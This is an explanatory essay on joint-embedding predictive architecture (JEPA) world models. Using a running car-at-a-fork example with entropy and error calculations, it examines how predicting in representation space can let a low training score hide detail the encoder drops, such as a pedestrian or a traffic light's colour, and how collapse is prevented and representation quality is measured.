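# Whether predicting in abstract representation space hides what a world model cannot predict

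## What is prediction in representation space?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, often given an action. For example, it might predict where a ball will roll, or what a robot's camera will show after the arm has moved. A generative world model predicts the observation, which is raw sensor data such as the pixels of the next video frames. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a representation of that observation, which is a list of numbers that a neural network called the encoder computes from the frames. In a lecture slide, LeCun (2022), who proposed JEPA, describes the generative architecture as predicting the observation y and the joint-embedding architecture as predicting an abstract representation of y.

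A representation can omit whatever is hard to predict. This is the appeal of a JEPA, but it is also a concern, because the model can score well without predicting the hard parts of a scene, and someone who sees only the score may not realize that anything is missing.

Take a car that approaches a fork in a tree-lined road. Clip x ends just before the fork, and clip y begins two seconds later. Of the cars that pass here, 70% go left and 30% go right. A generative model has to fill in all of y: the car on one road or the other, but also every leaf, the shadows and the grain of the asphalt. Nobody can get the leaves right, and in a plain pixel-by-pixel score a wrong leaf pixel costs as much as a wrong car pixel. A JEPA has to produce only the numbers its encoder would compute from y. Ideally those numbers fix the car's position, heading and speed and are silent about the leaves. Assran, Bardes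 and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, the report on Meta's large video JEPA, give the path of a moving object as something worth predicting and the exact place of each blade of grass as something to ignore. For surgical video, *OmniRAS* (2026) names smoke and glints of light as the things to ignore. (LeCun's full case for the design, and the replies to it, come later.)

### The parts of a JEPA

One encoder turns x into a representation $s_x$. Another, usually the same network or a near copy of it, turns y into $s_y$. A third network, the predictor, takes $s_x$ and computes a guess at $s_y$. It may also take a latent variable z, an extra input that stands for what the context does not settle, such as which road the car takes. The prediction error is the distance between the guess and the real thing:

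$$E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z))$$

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a small JEPA for control tasks, uses the squared distance for D, while V-JEPA 2 uses the sum of absolute differences. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor together to make the error small. The observation y enters the formula only through $s_y$, so anything the encoder leaves out of $s_y$ has no effect on the error.

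The size of a representation is a poor guide to what information it contains. Compression sometimes causes the omissions, and LeWorldModel reduces a frame to 192 numbers. But the robot version of V-JEPA 2 turns a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, about 197,000 colour values, into a grid of some 360,000 numbers.

In a simplified version of the fork, the representation holds two numbers, the car's distance past the fork and its side, with −1 for left and +1 for right. Two seconds later, the car is at (3, −1) in seven cases out of ten and at (3, +1) in the other three. Without a latent variable, the predictor must give one answer. The answer that minimizes the average squared distance is the mean, (3, −0.4), which is a spot on the grass between the two roads. The answer that minimizes the average absolute distance is the median, (3, −1), which has an error of 0 when the car goes left and 2 when it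 goes right. Someone who already knew that only −1 and +1 can occur could calculate the odds from the −0.4, but nothing in the output distinguishes it from a firm prediction that the car will drive onto the grass.

A latent variable z fixes part of this. If the predictor outputs the left road when z = 0 and the right road when z = 1, we can wait until y is observed and pick the z that gives the smaller error. That error is zero whichever way the car went. The model now represents both futures but still not their probabilities, since the error would also be zero if cars turned right only once in a thousand times. The designer also has to limit how much information z can carry. If z could carry all of $s_y$, the predictor could copy it to the output, and every conceivable future would get an error of zero.

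Most working systems don't use the latent variable z. The predictor in V-JEPA 2 receives markers for the positions of the hidden patches, and the one in LeWorldModel receives the robot's action. Neither training formula includes z, so a given context and action produce only one predicted representation. *VJEPA* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic variant, likewise describes the original V-JEPA's objective as deterministic regression.

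### Collapse

The prediction error can fall to zero if the encoder gives every input the same representation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, gives the example E(o) = 0 for every observation o. Researchers call this failure collapse, and the error formula does nothing to prevent it. Partial collapse is harder to notice than total collapse, which makes the model useless for everything. An encoder that keeps the car's speed but gives the left road and the right road the same representation also lowers the error, because the model no longer has to predict which road the car will take.

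V-JEPA 2 prevents collapse with a slowly updated target encoder. Training adjusts the encoder that reads the visible part of the clip, while a second copy supplies the targets and receives no training signal (a stop-gradient). The second copy's weights are a running average of the first's, for instance 99.9% old average and 0.1% new weights at each step. The intuition is that this stops the two encoders from quickly converging on a constant output. It works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that it has little theoretical support, because the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective.

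Variance and covariance terms address the problem more directly. A method called VICReg adds a penalty when any component of the representation varies too little across a batch of inputs, and another when two components vary together and so duplicate each other. In the toy example, a side-of-road number stuck at one value would incur the first penalty. PLDM, a JEPA world model from 2025, builds on VICReg and has seven loss terms to balance, which makes its training noisy, according to Maes and colleagues.

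LeWorldModel's loss has two terms, the prediction error and a Gaussian constraint called SIGReg. SIGReg projects a batch of representations onto 1,024 random directions, which gives a list of numbers for each direction. It measures how far each list departs from a bell curve and averages the results. This average is multiplied by a weight (0.1 by default) and added to the loss. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a distribution is Gaussian if its projection onto every direction is Gaussian. A constant representation fails the test in every direction. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) stresses that earlier methods, by contrast, prevent collapse only implicitly and leave the distribution of representations unspecified.

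The constraint can hurt performance in simple environments. LeWorldModel did worse than PLDM in Two-Room, a task in which a dot moves between two rooms, and its developers suspect that the task has too few degrees of freedom to fill a high-dimensional Gaussian. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which too little constraint causes collapse and too much impoverishes the representations. It loosens the constraint by applying it only within smaller subspaces.

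All these devices force representations to vary, but they do not determine what the variation represents. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026), which applies the LeWorldModel training recipe to outdoor robot data, points out that SIGReg does not specify which directions of variation matter. An encoder could satisfy it by encoding the side of the road or the brightness of the sky. The depth-regularised version therefore adds a push towards physical structure.

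### What people use these models for

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video paired with records of the arm's movements. To make a robot reach for something, an operator supplies a picture of the goal. The system encodes the picture, uses the predictor to test many action sequences, and selects the one whose predicted representation is closest to the goal's. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new image and replans. On arms in two labs that had contributed no training data, this method brought the gripper within 4 centimetres of its target in all three reaching tests.

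After training, the distance D is also used to score plans. If the encoder discards whether a cup is full, a plan that spills the cup and a plan that doesn't can get the same score.

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor model that aims at finer spatial detail. It reports a success rate in real-robot grasping 20 percentage points above that of V-JEPA 2-AC, along with results in robot navigation and depth estimation. OmniRAS continues V-JEPA 2.1's training on recordings of robot-assisted surgery. LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. In simulated tasks it plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a rival built on a large pre-trained encoder. *LeWAM* (2026), one of its offshoots, models the world and the robot's actions together, and its ethics statement calls for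 independent safety mechanisms on physical robots. LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion to build on the JEPA, with the health-technology firm Nabla as an early partner, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* (2026).

### Between pixels and representations

The two-way contrast drawn so far is too simple. World models in general encode observations into compact states and learn the dynamics there, according to *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026). In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) arranges them on a spectrum. Models that reconstruct pixels are at one end, followed by models that predict discrete tokens (codes for image patches), then JEPAs, and further along, systems such as MuZero, which keep only information relevant to the value of an action. Researchers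 disagree about where to place some models. Kim classes IRIS, a model for video games, as a token predictor, while Maes and colleagues list it with the models that work in pixel space.

Many generative world models predict in a representation and keep a decoder, a network that turns a representation back into an observation. Dreamer, a family of models for training game-playing and robotic agents, predicts future states in a compact form. Latent diffusion video models produce a future by removing noise from a compressed code, which a decoder then turns into frames. Cosmos, the video model that Assran and colleagues compared with V-JEPA 2-AC, is of this kind. These models differ from a JEPA in whether training penalizes omissions. When training includes reconstruction, a tree missing from the decoded frame increases the loss, though perhaps not by much if the tree is small. A JEPA is trained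 without reconstruction, so its encoder can leave out the tree without that penalty.

Some systems predict the representations of an encoder that was trained beforehand and then frozen. DINO-WM trains a predictor on top of DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images. Because the encoder is frozen, its representations cannot collapse, but the predictor never has access to whatever DINOv2 discards. The same tradeoff applies to V-JEPA 2-AC, which has its own frozen encoder. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train the target encoder on pixel prediction, then freeze it and train a second network to predict its representations.

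A JEPA can also have a decoder. Maes and colleagues trained one for LeWorldModel, without affecting the model itself, and recovered recognisable scenes from the 192 numbers. In rollouts of a cube-moving task, the decoded images kept the overall layout but did not fully preserve finer details such as the angle of the robot's gripper. This sort of decoder produces images a person can look at, but it does not train the encoder to keep the angle.

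### Likelihood, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

Likelihood is the probability a model gives to the data actually observed. If a model gives 70% to left and 30% to right, and the car goes right, the likelihood is 0.3. Models are usually scored by the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which is 1.20 here and would have been 0.36 for a left turn. A higher score means the model gave the outcome less probability. For continuous quantities, the likelihood is a density. A model that spreads probability evenly over a half-metre range of car positions gives a density of 2 per metre inside that range and zero outside it. The prediction error of a JEPA is a distance on a scale set by the encoder, not a probability or a density.

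Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a model gave a 30% chance of a right turn at each of 100 approaches. It is calibrated on these cases if about 30 of the cars turned right, but not if 55 did. Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds, because a model that ignores the cars' indicator lights and gives 30% at every approach also passes the test if about 30% of all cars turn right.

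Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or hidden facts in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of data, information or capacity. Suppose one model has seen two cars at a new fork, one going each way, and another has seen 10,000 cars, split evenly. Both assign a 50% probability to a left turn. For the 10,000-car model, nearly all the uncertainty is aleatoric, because the long-run share of left turns is almost certainly between 49% and 51% and seeing more cars will not help it predict the next one. For the two-car model, the share could be nearly anything. If all shares are treated as equally plausible at the start, the 95% range after two cars is 9% to 91%. This extra uncertainty is epistemic, and seeing more cars would reduce it.

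How random the future appears depends on what information the model's representation keeps. Suppose 95% of cars with their right indicator on turn right. If the representation includes the indicator, the model can predict a right turn for these cars with 95% confidence. If the encoder drops it, the model might only be able to predict the direction with 70/30 odds, and that uncertainty looks like chance in the world even though the indicator was visible in the video.

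### Four meanings of "cannot predict"

At the fork, the phrase "what the model cannot predict" could refer to any of these:

- Detail the model does not represent. Every arrangement of the leaves gives the same representation. The set of all observations that share one representation is a level set, and within it the model draws no distinctions.
- Spread among outcomes it does represent. The representation separates left from right, and the context does not settle which will happen.
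- Ignorance from lack of data. It snows, and the training videos contained no snow. The predictor still outputs a list of numbers in the usual format.
- Plain error. The data were ample and the outcome was predictable, but the predictor puts the car ten metres too far along. Long forecasts are prone to this, because each step starts from the last step's output and the mistakes add up.

The last three can all raise the prediction error once y is observed, although a single large error does not show which of them caused it. Unrepresented detail has no such effect, because two futures in the same level set have the same $s_y$ and therefore the same error. Such detail can still raise the error later if it affects something the encoder does represent. For example, if the encoder does not distinguish a child's ball at the roadside from a leaf, the error stays low until the driver brakes for the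 ball.

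## Why leave unpredictable detail out, and what do critics object to?

LeCun's case for the JEPA starts with details that a video model has little hope of predicting correctly. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper on how to build an autonomous agent, LeCun (2022) gives the examples of the texture of a carpet, the leaves of a tree in the wind and the ripples on a pond. He claims that nobody can predict these accurately over long periods or without enormous resources, not that they are unpredictable in principle.

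LeCun notes that early video predictors without latent variables produced blurry frames. They averaged over many possible futures, just as averaging two roads put the car on the grass. Adding a latent variable to a generative model reduces the blur, but LeCun thinks the latent variable then has to hold too much. A generative model has no abstract representation of y, so everything it cannot predict must go into the latent variable, including the leaves. In a JEPA, the encoder can discard the leaves, so the latent variable only has to represent the choice of road.

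Leaving out unpredictable detail has a respectable precedent in science. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in a published conversation, discuss fluid dynamics, where an engineer may need only the lift and drag on a body. A neural network can learn to predict such properties at a coarse scale for systems too large to simulate in detail. LeCun (2025), in the September lecture slides *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, likewise compares the JEPA with traditional physics, which looks for a description of a system's state that allows predictions and leaves out what is irrelevant and unpredictable. The analogy holds only up to a point, because the engineer chose lift and drag and knows that the position of each eddy is missing, whereas a JEPA's training determines what is left out without producing a list of it.

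The right level of detail also depends on how far ahead the model predicts. In LeCun's example, a driver can predict the car's path over the next few seconds from the steering and the pedals. Over a longer trip, the exact path depends on traffic lights and other cars, but the driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive. LeCun therefore proposes a stack of JEPAs, in which lower levels keep a lot of detail for short forecasts and higher levels drop most of it for long ones.

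### How training is supposed to limit the losses

An encoder with permission to drop things might drop too much. LeCun's answer is a set of four training criteria:

1. $s_x$ should contain as much information as possible about x.
2. $s_y$ should contain as much information as possible about y.
3. $s_y$ should be easy to predict from $s_x$.
4. The latent variable should contain as little information as possible.

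The first two criteria conflict with the third. They favor the smallest possible level sets, so that few different observations share a representation. If the whole frame could be recovered from its representation, each level set would contain only one observation, but $s_y$ would then include every leaf and the predictor would fail. Training has to balance the criteria, and LeCun expects the first two to keep the ignored information to a minimum.

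Minimum information concerns only the amount of information, though, and none of the four criteria concerns its importance. LeCun acknowledges that the architectures of the encoders and the predictor implicitly determine what is predictable and what goes unrepresented. To preserve particular information, he suggests adding prediction heads, small networks trained to predict a task-relevant variable from the predicted representation. A driving model, for example, could have a head for the colour of the traffic light. If the encoder drops the colour, the head's loss rises, and training pushes the colour back into the representation. This works for variables that are easy to derive from the data and that somebody already knows are relevant.

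The 2025 slides weaken the assurance about minimum loss. To maximise information, we would want a lower bound on it, a value the true amount cannot fall below. LeCun says that no such bounds exist and that we have only upper bounds. This is a problem because components of a representation may depend on each other in ways that the training formula does not check. For example, let one component a take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and let another be b = a². Their covariance is zero, so a penalty on covariance has no effect, yet b adds no information beyond a. Training can therefore raise the upper bound on the information in a representation while the actual amount stays well below it. For this reason, I read "kept to a minimum" in the 2022 paper as a design goal, not something the training methods guarantee.

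### What the design gives up

In the 2022 paper, LeCun requires a world model only to indicate whether a candidate y is compatible with a given x, which is a weaker requirement than forecasting y. The model assigns each pair a number called the energy, which should be low for compatible pairs and high for others. In a JEPA, the energy is the smallest prediction error that any value of z gives.

Several futures can have low energy, either through different values of z, one for each road, or because they have the same representation, in which case their energy is identical. LeCun presents shared representations as a strength because one representation can stand for countless arrangements of leaves. He also acknowledges a drawback, which is that "we lose the ability to generate outputs". The model cannot easily go from x to an actual y that a person could look at.

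He also deliberately gives up probabilities. The energy need not be the logarithm of a probability, and he argues that video has too many dimensions for uncertainty to be represented by a normalised distribution, one whose probabilities add up to 1. At the fork, a two-valued z gives both turns energy 0. The slides give the standard formula for turning energies into probabilities, the Gibbs distribution, which makes probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$ for some positive constant β. Equal energies give equal probabilities, so the formula yields 50/50 at a fork where the true split is 70/30.

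The design does have a place where the 70/30 could go. LeCun attaches a penalty R(z) to the latent variable to limit its information, and at planning time the system can treat this penalty as a negative log probability:

$$P(z) = e^{-R(z)}$$

If R is 0.36 for left and 1.20 for right, sampling z gives a left turn about 70% of the time. A planner can then draw many samples and choose actions that keep the average cost low, or both the average and the variance low if it has to avoid risk. Ten successive two-way forks make 1,024 possible futures, so the planner has to prune. LeCun leaves open where good values of R come from. They could be constants, or another network could compute them from the current situation. He lists how to limit the latent variable as an unsolved question, and he describes no mechanism for exploring its possible values systematically.

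The September 2025 slides are worded more confidently. According to them, "uncertainty in outcome can be predicted and quantified" in a world model with latent variables, and planning can consider the worst or average case. This fairly describes the blueprint, but most working systems leave out the latent variable.

### Seven sources of uncertainty

The 2022 paper also lists reasons why a prediction about the world may be uncertain. The fork offers an example of each.

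| Source of uncertainty | LeCun's label | At the fork |
|---|---|---|
| The world is random | Aleatoric, type 1 | The driver picks a road by a truly random process |
| The world is deterministic but chaotic | Aleatoric, type 2 | Leaves move in a gusty wind |
| The world is deterministic but only partly observable | Aleatoric, type 3 | The driver's destination is in her head |
| The world is observable, but the sensors capture only part of it | Epistemic, type 1 | The indicator light is outside the camera's view |
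| The representation lacks information needed for accurate prediction | Epistemic, type 2 | The indicator is in the frame, but the encoder drops it |
| The model has too little representational power | Epistemic, type 3 | The predictor is too simple to capture a skid |
| The model had too little training data | Epistemic, type 4 | It snows, and no training clip contained snow |

The fifth row matters most here because it includes the encoder itself as a possible source of ignorance. However, dropping the indicator raises the average prediction error, because the representation still records which road the car took and the predictor has less information to predict it from.

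Now suppose the encoder drops the colour of the traffic light from every frame. Like any unrepresented detail, the colour then adds nothing to the error by itself. None of the seven rows clearly fits this case, because they all concern uncertainty about a prediction, and the model makes no prediction about the colour. One could stretch the fifth row to cover it by reading "accurate prediction" as prediction of the world rather than of the next representation, but the JEPA's own error measures only how well it predicts the representation.

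LeCun's general remedy is to put whatever is random about the prediction into the latent variable. This works well for the first three rows and badly for the last two, because a choice between z = 0 and z = 1 can represent "left or right" but has no obvious way to represent "this model has never seen snow".

### A test with a moving point

*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leaving detail out helps, using a simulated point mass, a dot that moves in two dimensions when the model pushes it. The models receive the dot's position and velocity only indirectly, through a longer list of numbers. Some of these are simple functions of the dot's state, some are more complicated functions of it, and some are random. The random numbers are unrelated to the dot or the task and represent unpredictable detail, like the leaves.

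Cui and colleagues trained two kinds of model with the same encoder and predictor. One kind predicts the representation three steps ahead. The other passes its prediction through a decoder, and its loss is the squared difference from the real observation at that step. Each model must then steer the dot to a goal, replanning after every action as V-JEPA 2-AC does. A run succeeds if the dot's true position comes within 0.08 of the goal, so neither model benefits from its own way of measuring distance.

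The researchers varied how many planning steps the goal required:

- At 1 or 5 steps, both kinds of model had nearly perfect success rates.
- At 10 steps, predicting observations worked very well at low noise and predicting representations did worse. The two became comparable as the noise increased.
- At 15 and 20 steps, they were close at low noise, and predicting representations tended to do better at high noise.
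- At 25 steps, the success rate for predicting observations dropped sharply, and predicting representations stayed noticeably ahead at most noise levels.

This is real support for LeCun, though the advantage disappears, and even reverses, on shorter tasks with little noise. But "noise level" in this experiment means the weight that the random numbers carry in the reconstruction loss. Raising it increases the observation-predicting model's penalty for failing to predict something unpredictable, while the other model's loss doesn't contain that weight at all. When the two models' results converge at 10 steps, it is probably because the observation-predicting model got worse. The setup is fairly reasonable, since a video full of foliage might well have a similar effect on a pixel score. However, a designer who knew which inputs were noise could give them less weight, and the low-noise results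 suggest that predicting observations would then hold up much better, at least up to 20 steps.

The paper's theory explains why there should be a trade-off. For a given action a, imagine a large table that records how often each observation follows each other one. Mathematically, such a table breaks down into separate patterns of decreasing strength $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ (its singular values, after a normalisation). A representation of k numbers can capture at most the k strongest patterns. The best achievable training loss, apart from a constant, is what remains:

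$$\sum_{i>k} \sigma_i^2(a)$$

A larger k reduces the error from leaving detail out, but it increases the error from learning, because the model has more to learn from the same amount of data. Predicting observations is the extreme case, which leaves nothing out and gives the model the most to learn. Cui and colleagues show that the sum of the two errors bounds how much worse a plan can be than the best plan, and that this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps.

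Two features of the theory limit its use for judging whether a JEPA hides what it cannot predict. First, the result for plans of several steps assumes that an observation and an action determine the next observation exactly, which excludes the random ripples that motivated the JEPA. Second, the formula ranks patterns by statistical strength, so a brake failure that occurs once in 100,000 clips ranks low, however much it matters to the passengers. Cui and colleagues themselves warn that compression may discard information relevant to actions. Their experiment wasn't designed to show whether anyone could detect such a loss, because it measured success but not whether a failing plan came with any warning.

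### The objection

The best-known complaint came in 2025 from Karl Friston, a computational neuroscientist at University College London. He said in Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* that V-JEPA was on the right track in imitating how brains model the world, but that it lacked "a proper encoding of uncertainty". According to the article, when past frames don't contain enough information to predict future ones, the prediction is uncertain, and V-JEPA does not quantify that uncertainty.

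Friston's complaint is about the spread among outcomes that the representation distinguishes, so a model could address it without predicting pixels. At the fork, the model could give 70% to one representation and 30% to another, and probabilistic versions of the JEPA try to do something like this. LeCun's blueprint has a place for that spread, though V-JEPA leaves it out, so he and Friston disagree less than it might seem.

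A more serious objection applies even to a JEPA with perfect probabilities. LeCun describes the detail an encoder should drop as both irrelevant and unpredictable. Leaves are a persuasive example because they are usually both, but many unpredictable things are highly relevant, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The Quanta article argues in favour of V-JEPA by saying that a model working in pixels might attend to moving leaves and miss the colour of a traffic light. But a JEPA could lose the light's colour too. If the clip doesn't show when the light will change, its colour two seconds later is as hard to predict as the leaves, and dropping it reduces the prediction error in the same way.

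Suppose an encoder drops the colour of a traffic light. The model can still be perfectly calibrated about which road the car will take, but it cannot assign a probability to a red light, because futures with a red or green light have the same representation. As with the spilled cup, a planner then has no basis for choosing the safer action, and no confidence measure computed from those representations can show the operator that the colour is missing.

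Defenders of the JEPA have several replies. The criteria that maximise information discourage the encoder from dropping the traffic light, and the light may well survive if the representation has enough room. Experiments would have to show which features trained encoders lose. A prediction head for the light would also protect it, if the designers thought to include one. LeCun's full agent has a configurator, a module that would prime perception for the current task and could presumably make it pick out traffic lights during driving. However, he calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

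The defenders can also point out that predicting pixels offers limited protection against hidden errors. A traffic light that covers 10 by 10 pixels in a frame of 256 by 256 makes up about 0.15% of the image, so a generative model can get its colour wrong with little effect on its average score. The error still affects the score slightly, though, and the wrong colour appears in a frame that someone can compare with the video. If a JEPA has dropped the colour, neither its score nor its predicted representation contains any information about it.

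## What does the training score fail to count?

A short calculation shows how much uncertainty a JEPA's score can leave out when its encoder drops a detail such as the colour of a traffic light.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, it equals $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, so a fair coin has 1 bit and 1,024 equally likely outcomes have 10 bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty about the observation Y that remains once the context X is known.

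Suppose that observations are discrete, as digital video frames are, and that the encoder is deterministic, so that each observation has exactly one representation $S_Y$. Anyone who knows Y can compute $S_Y$, so the uncertainty about the two together is just the uncertainty about Y. But we could also learn them in the opposite order, by finding out the representation and then which observation in its level set occurred. By the chain rule for entropy, the uncertainties of these steps add up to the same total:

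$$H(Y|X) = H(S_Y|X) + H(Y|S_Y, X)$$

We call $H(S_Y|X)$ the represented uncertainty and $H(Y|S_Y, X)$ the unrepresented uncertainty. A different encoder can move uncertainty from one to the other but cannot change their sum.

If a model gives probabilities for observations, its average score, the negative logarithm of the likelihood, cannot fall below the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$, and any error in its probabilities raises the score further. Omitting detail, such as the leaves, from the model's internal state does not lower the score. The model then has to spread its probability over all possible leaf patterns, so the score still includes the bits for the leaves.

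In a JEPA, the prediction error reflects only uncertainty about what the encoder represents. Leaving unpredictable details out of the representation therefore lowers the error, just as better prediction does, and only the anti-collapse terms counteract this omission.

### The fork in bits

To keep the numbers simple, suppose that cars at the fork now go left and right equally often. The leaves form one of 1,024 equally likely patterns, and a pedestrian steps onto the road in 1 clip out of 100. The turn, the leaves and the pedestrian are independent of each other and of the context. The turn then contributes 1 bit, the leaves 10 bits, and the pedestrian

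$$-0.01 \log_2 0.01 - 0.99 \log_2 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits.}$$

| What the encoder drops | Represented uncertainty (bits) | Unrepresented uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.08 | 0 |
| The leaves | 1.08 | 10 |
| The leaves and the pedestrian | 1.00 | 10.08 |
| The leaves, the pedestrian and the turn | 0 | 11.08 |

The middle column gives the best possible average score for a model that assigns probabilities to representations. A JEPA's error is measured as a distance, not in bits, but it can also reach zero in the last row, where the context fully determines the representation. A calibrated model of the observations scores 11.08 bits regardless of what information it keeps internally.

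LeCun's design is meant to produce the encoder that drops only the leaves. An encoder that also drops the pedestrian loses what a driver most needs to know, but the represented uncertainty falls from 1.08 bits to 1.00, so someone who saw only these numbers would think the model had improved slightly.

Even the encoder in the last row has not necessarily collapsed, because the table counts only what the context leaves open. The encoder can still record the width of the road, the colour of the car and the weather, which differ from clip to clip but stay the same for two seconds. These features can supply all the variation that VICReg or SIGReg requires, and the predictor can predict them all correctly. The model then has zero prediction error and varied representations, but it cannot distinguish between the futures that the context leaves open.

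The anti-collapse terms give some protection if the representation has more room than the predictable features can fill, because the encoder then has to record something unpredictable. However, recording the leaves would satisfy those terms as well as recording the pedestrian would. A trained encoder may still record the pedestrian, but the score doesn't show whether it does.

### The same pedestrian in a generative model

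The full score in bits can also make a serious error look small. Suppose a generative model is right about the turn and the leaves but assigns a pedestrian a probability of one in a million. When a pedestrian appears, that part of the score is 19.9 bits, compared with 6.6 for a calibrated model. The whole clip scores 30.9 bits, while clips without a pedestrian score 11.0, so sorting the clips by score puts those with pedestrians at the top.

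However, the error barely changes the average score. The faulty model scores 11.20 bits and the calibrated one 11.08, a difference of about 0.12 bits, or 1%. The faulty model could even score slightly better on a small test. In 100 clips there is a 37% chance that no pedestrian appears, and the faulty model then gains from having assigned almost no probability to one. In real video, the rest of the score may also vary by far more than 13 bits from clip to clip, which would make the peak harder to spot.

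Still, there is a peak to look for, whereas a JEPA whose encoder has dropped the pedestrian produces none.

Neither kind of score measures consequences. Kim states a general version of this problem as a proposition that a state can contain everything needed to predict future observations and still lack distinctions needed to choose an action. For example, two roads may look identical on video while only one charges a toll, which the driver's account pays automatically. Even a perfect model of the video then gives no basis for preferring the free road. Kim concludes that researchers must evaluate a representation separately from the plans made with it.

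### What a squared distance conceals

A JEPA's score also loses information about the features that its encoder keeps. For models that use the squared distance, Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, sets out the reason. Let $g(s_x)$ be the predictor's output and $m(s_x)$ the true mean of $s_y$ in that context. Write the error $s_y - g$ as $(s_y - m) + (m - g)$, square it and take the average. The cross term vanishes because $s_y - m$ averages zero in every context, which leaves

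$$\mathbb{E}\|s_y - g(s_x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|s_y - m(s_x)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|m(s_x) - g(s_x)\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the spread of the outcomes, which no predictor can reduce for a given encoder. The second is the model's error, which is zero only if the predictor outputs the mean. If the two turns are equally likely and coded as −1 and +1, the best predictor outputs 0, which is again the spot on the grass, and its squared error is 1 on every clip.

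At a second fork, every driver signals, and the indicator light is visible in the context. A predictor too crude to use the light also outputs 0 and has an error of 1 on every clip. Its score is the same at both forks, even though the error is entirely due to chance at the first and entirely due to the model's failure to use the light at the second. Likelihood has a similar weakness, since a 50/50 forecast scores 1 bit at both forks. But that forecast shows the uncertainty before the car turns, and an output of 0 does not.

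The mean can coincide with a real outcome. Huang describes a case with three equally likely outcomes, at 0.8, 0 and −0.8. The best prediction is their mean, 0, which looks like a confident choice of the middle outcome, although the actual outcome is 0.8 away two times out of three.

The encoder also sets the scale of the error. If it codes the two roads as −0.1 and +0.1 instead of −1 and +1, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.01, although the model predicts the turn no better. Shrinking any representation to a tenth of its size divides the squared error by 100 and the absolute error by 10. Comparing two models' errors therefore requires knowing that their representations have the same scale.

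Some training methods fix the scale of the representations. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) introduced the SIGReg penalty, which pushes representations towards a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every direction. On that scale, a squared error of 1 per component means the predictor does no better than always guessing the overall average, and 0 means it is always right. A fixed scale makes errors easier to interpret, but it doesn't make models comparable, since one model may have an error of 0.2 in predicting road widths and another the same error in predicting pedestrians.

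With a fixed scale, representing a rare event also adds a large prediction error for the little information it carries. A component that records only the pedestrian, with mean 0 and variance 1, must be about −0.1 in 99 clips and 9.95 in the hundredth. The context doesn't help predict the pedestrian, so the component's average squared error is 1. This is the same as for the turn, even though the pedestrian accounts for 0.08 bits and the turn for a whole bit. If the encoder replaces the component with a predictable feature, that error disappears. SIGReg also discourages the encoder from keeping the component, because a bell curve almost never produces a value ten standard deviations from the mean. The encoder could avoid most of the penalty by recording the pedestrian as a small shift in some other component, but a planner that measures distances between representations would then give the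 pedestrian very little weight.

### Does the loss track the quality of the encoder?

A low loss could hide the fact that an encoder has discarded useful features, but the loss might still be a good guide in practice if encoders that predict well usually keep those features. Researchers test this with probes, small classifiers that they train on a frozen encoder's representations. They usually choose a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in a representation, and use its accuracy to measure the representation's quality.

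The early answer was that the loss was a poor guide. JEPAs belong to a broader family of joint-embedding methods, many of which train an encoder to give two altered versions of an image matching representations. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, observed that these methods produce no reconstructions in which a person could see that training had failed, and that their loss values are uninformative too. As a substitute they proposed the effective rank, which measures how many directions the representations really use. It is computed from the singular values $\sigma_k$ of a table of representations, which measure its size along separate directions:

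$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give a RankMe of 4. If one makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2, a sign of partial collapse. In tests with 110 models, five training methods and 11 datasets, RankMe worked well for choosing training settings without labels. But Garrido and colleagues warn against using it to compare different methods. They also found that a high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance. For example, the VICReg model with the highest rank was not the best at telling car models apart.

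RankMe measures how evenly the representations spread, regardless of what they record, so a thousand independent details of the leaves could give it a high value. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *LiDAR* that even a random encoder can have a high effective rank. When they trained I-JEPA, a JEPA for still images, the rank rose early and then fell, and accuracy was highest far from the rank's peak.

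Their alternative, LiDAR, uses several altered versions of each image. It compares the differences between images with the scatter among versions of the same image, then computes the effective rank of the result. This discounts variation that does not help distinguish one image from another. Across I-JEPA models for which the researchers varied one setting at a time, LiDAR's ranking agreed with the probe's at a Kendall's τ of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for RankMe. Ignoring ties, LiDAR put about 91% of pairs of models in the same order as the probe, and RankMe about 79%. When the researchers varied all the settings at random, the two measures did almost equally well (0.84 against 0.83), and a version of RankMe that uses altered images did best, at 0.90. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) advises caution with such measures because their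 reliability depends on the architecture and the training objective.

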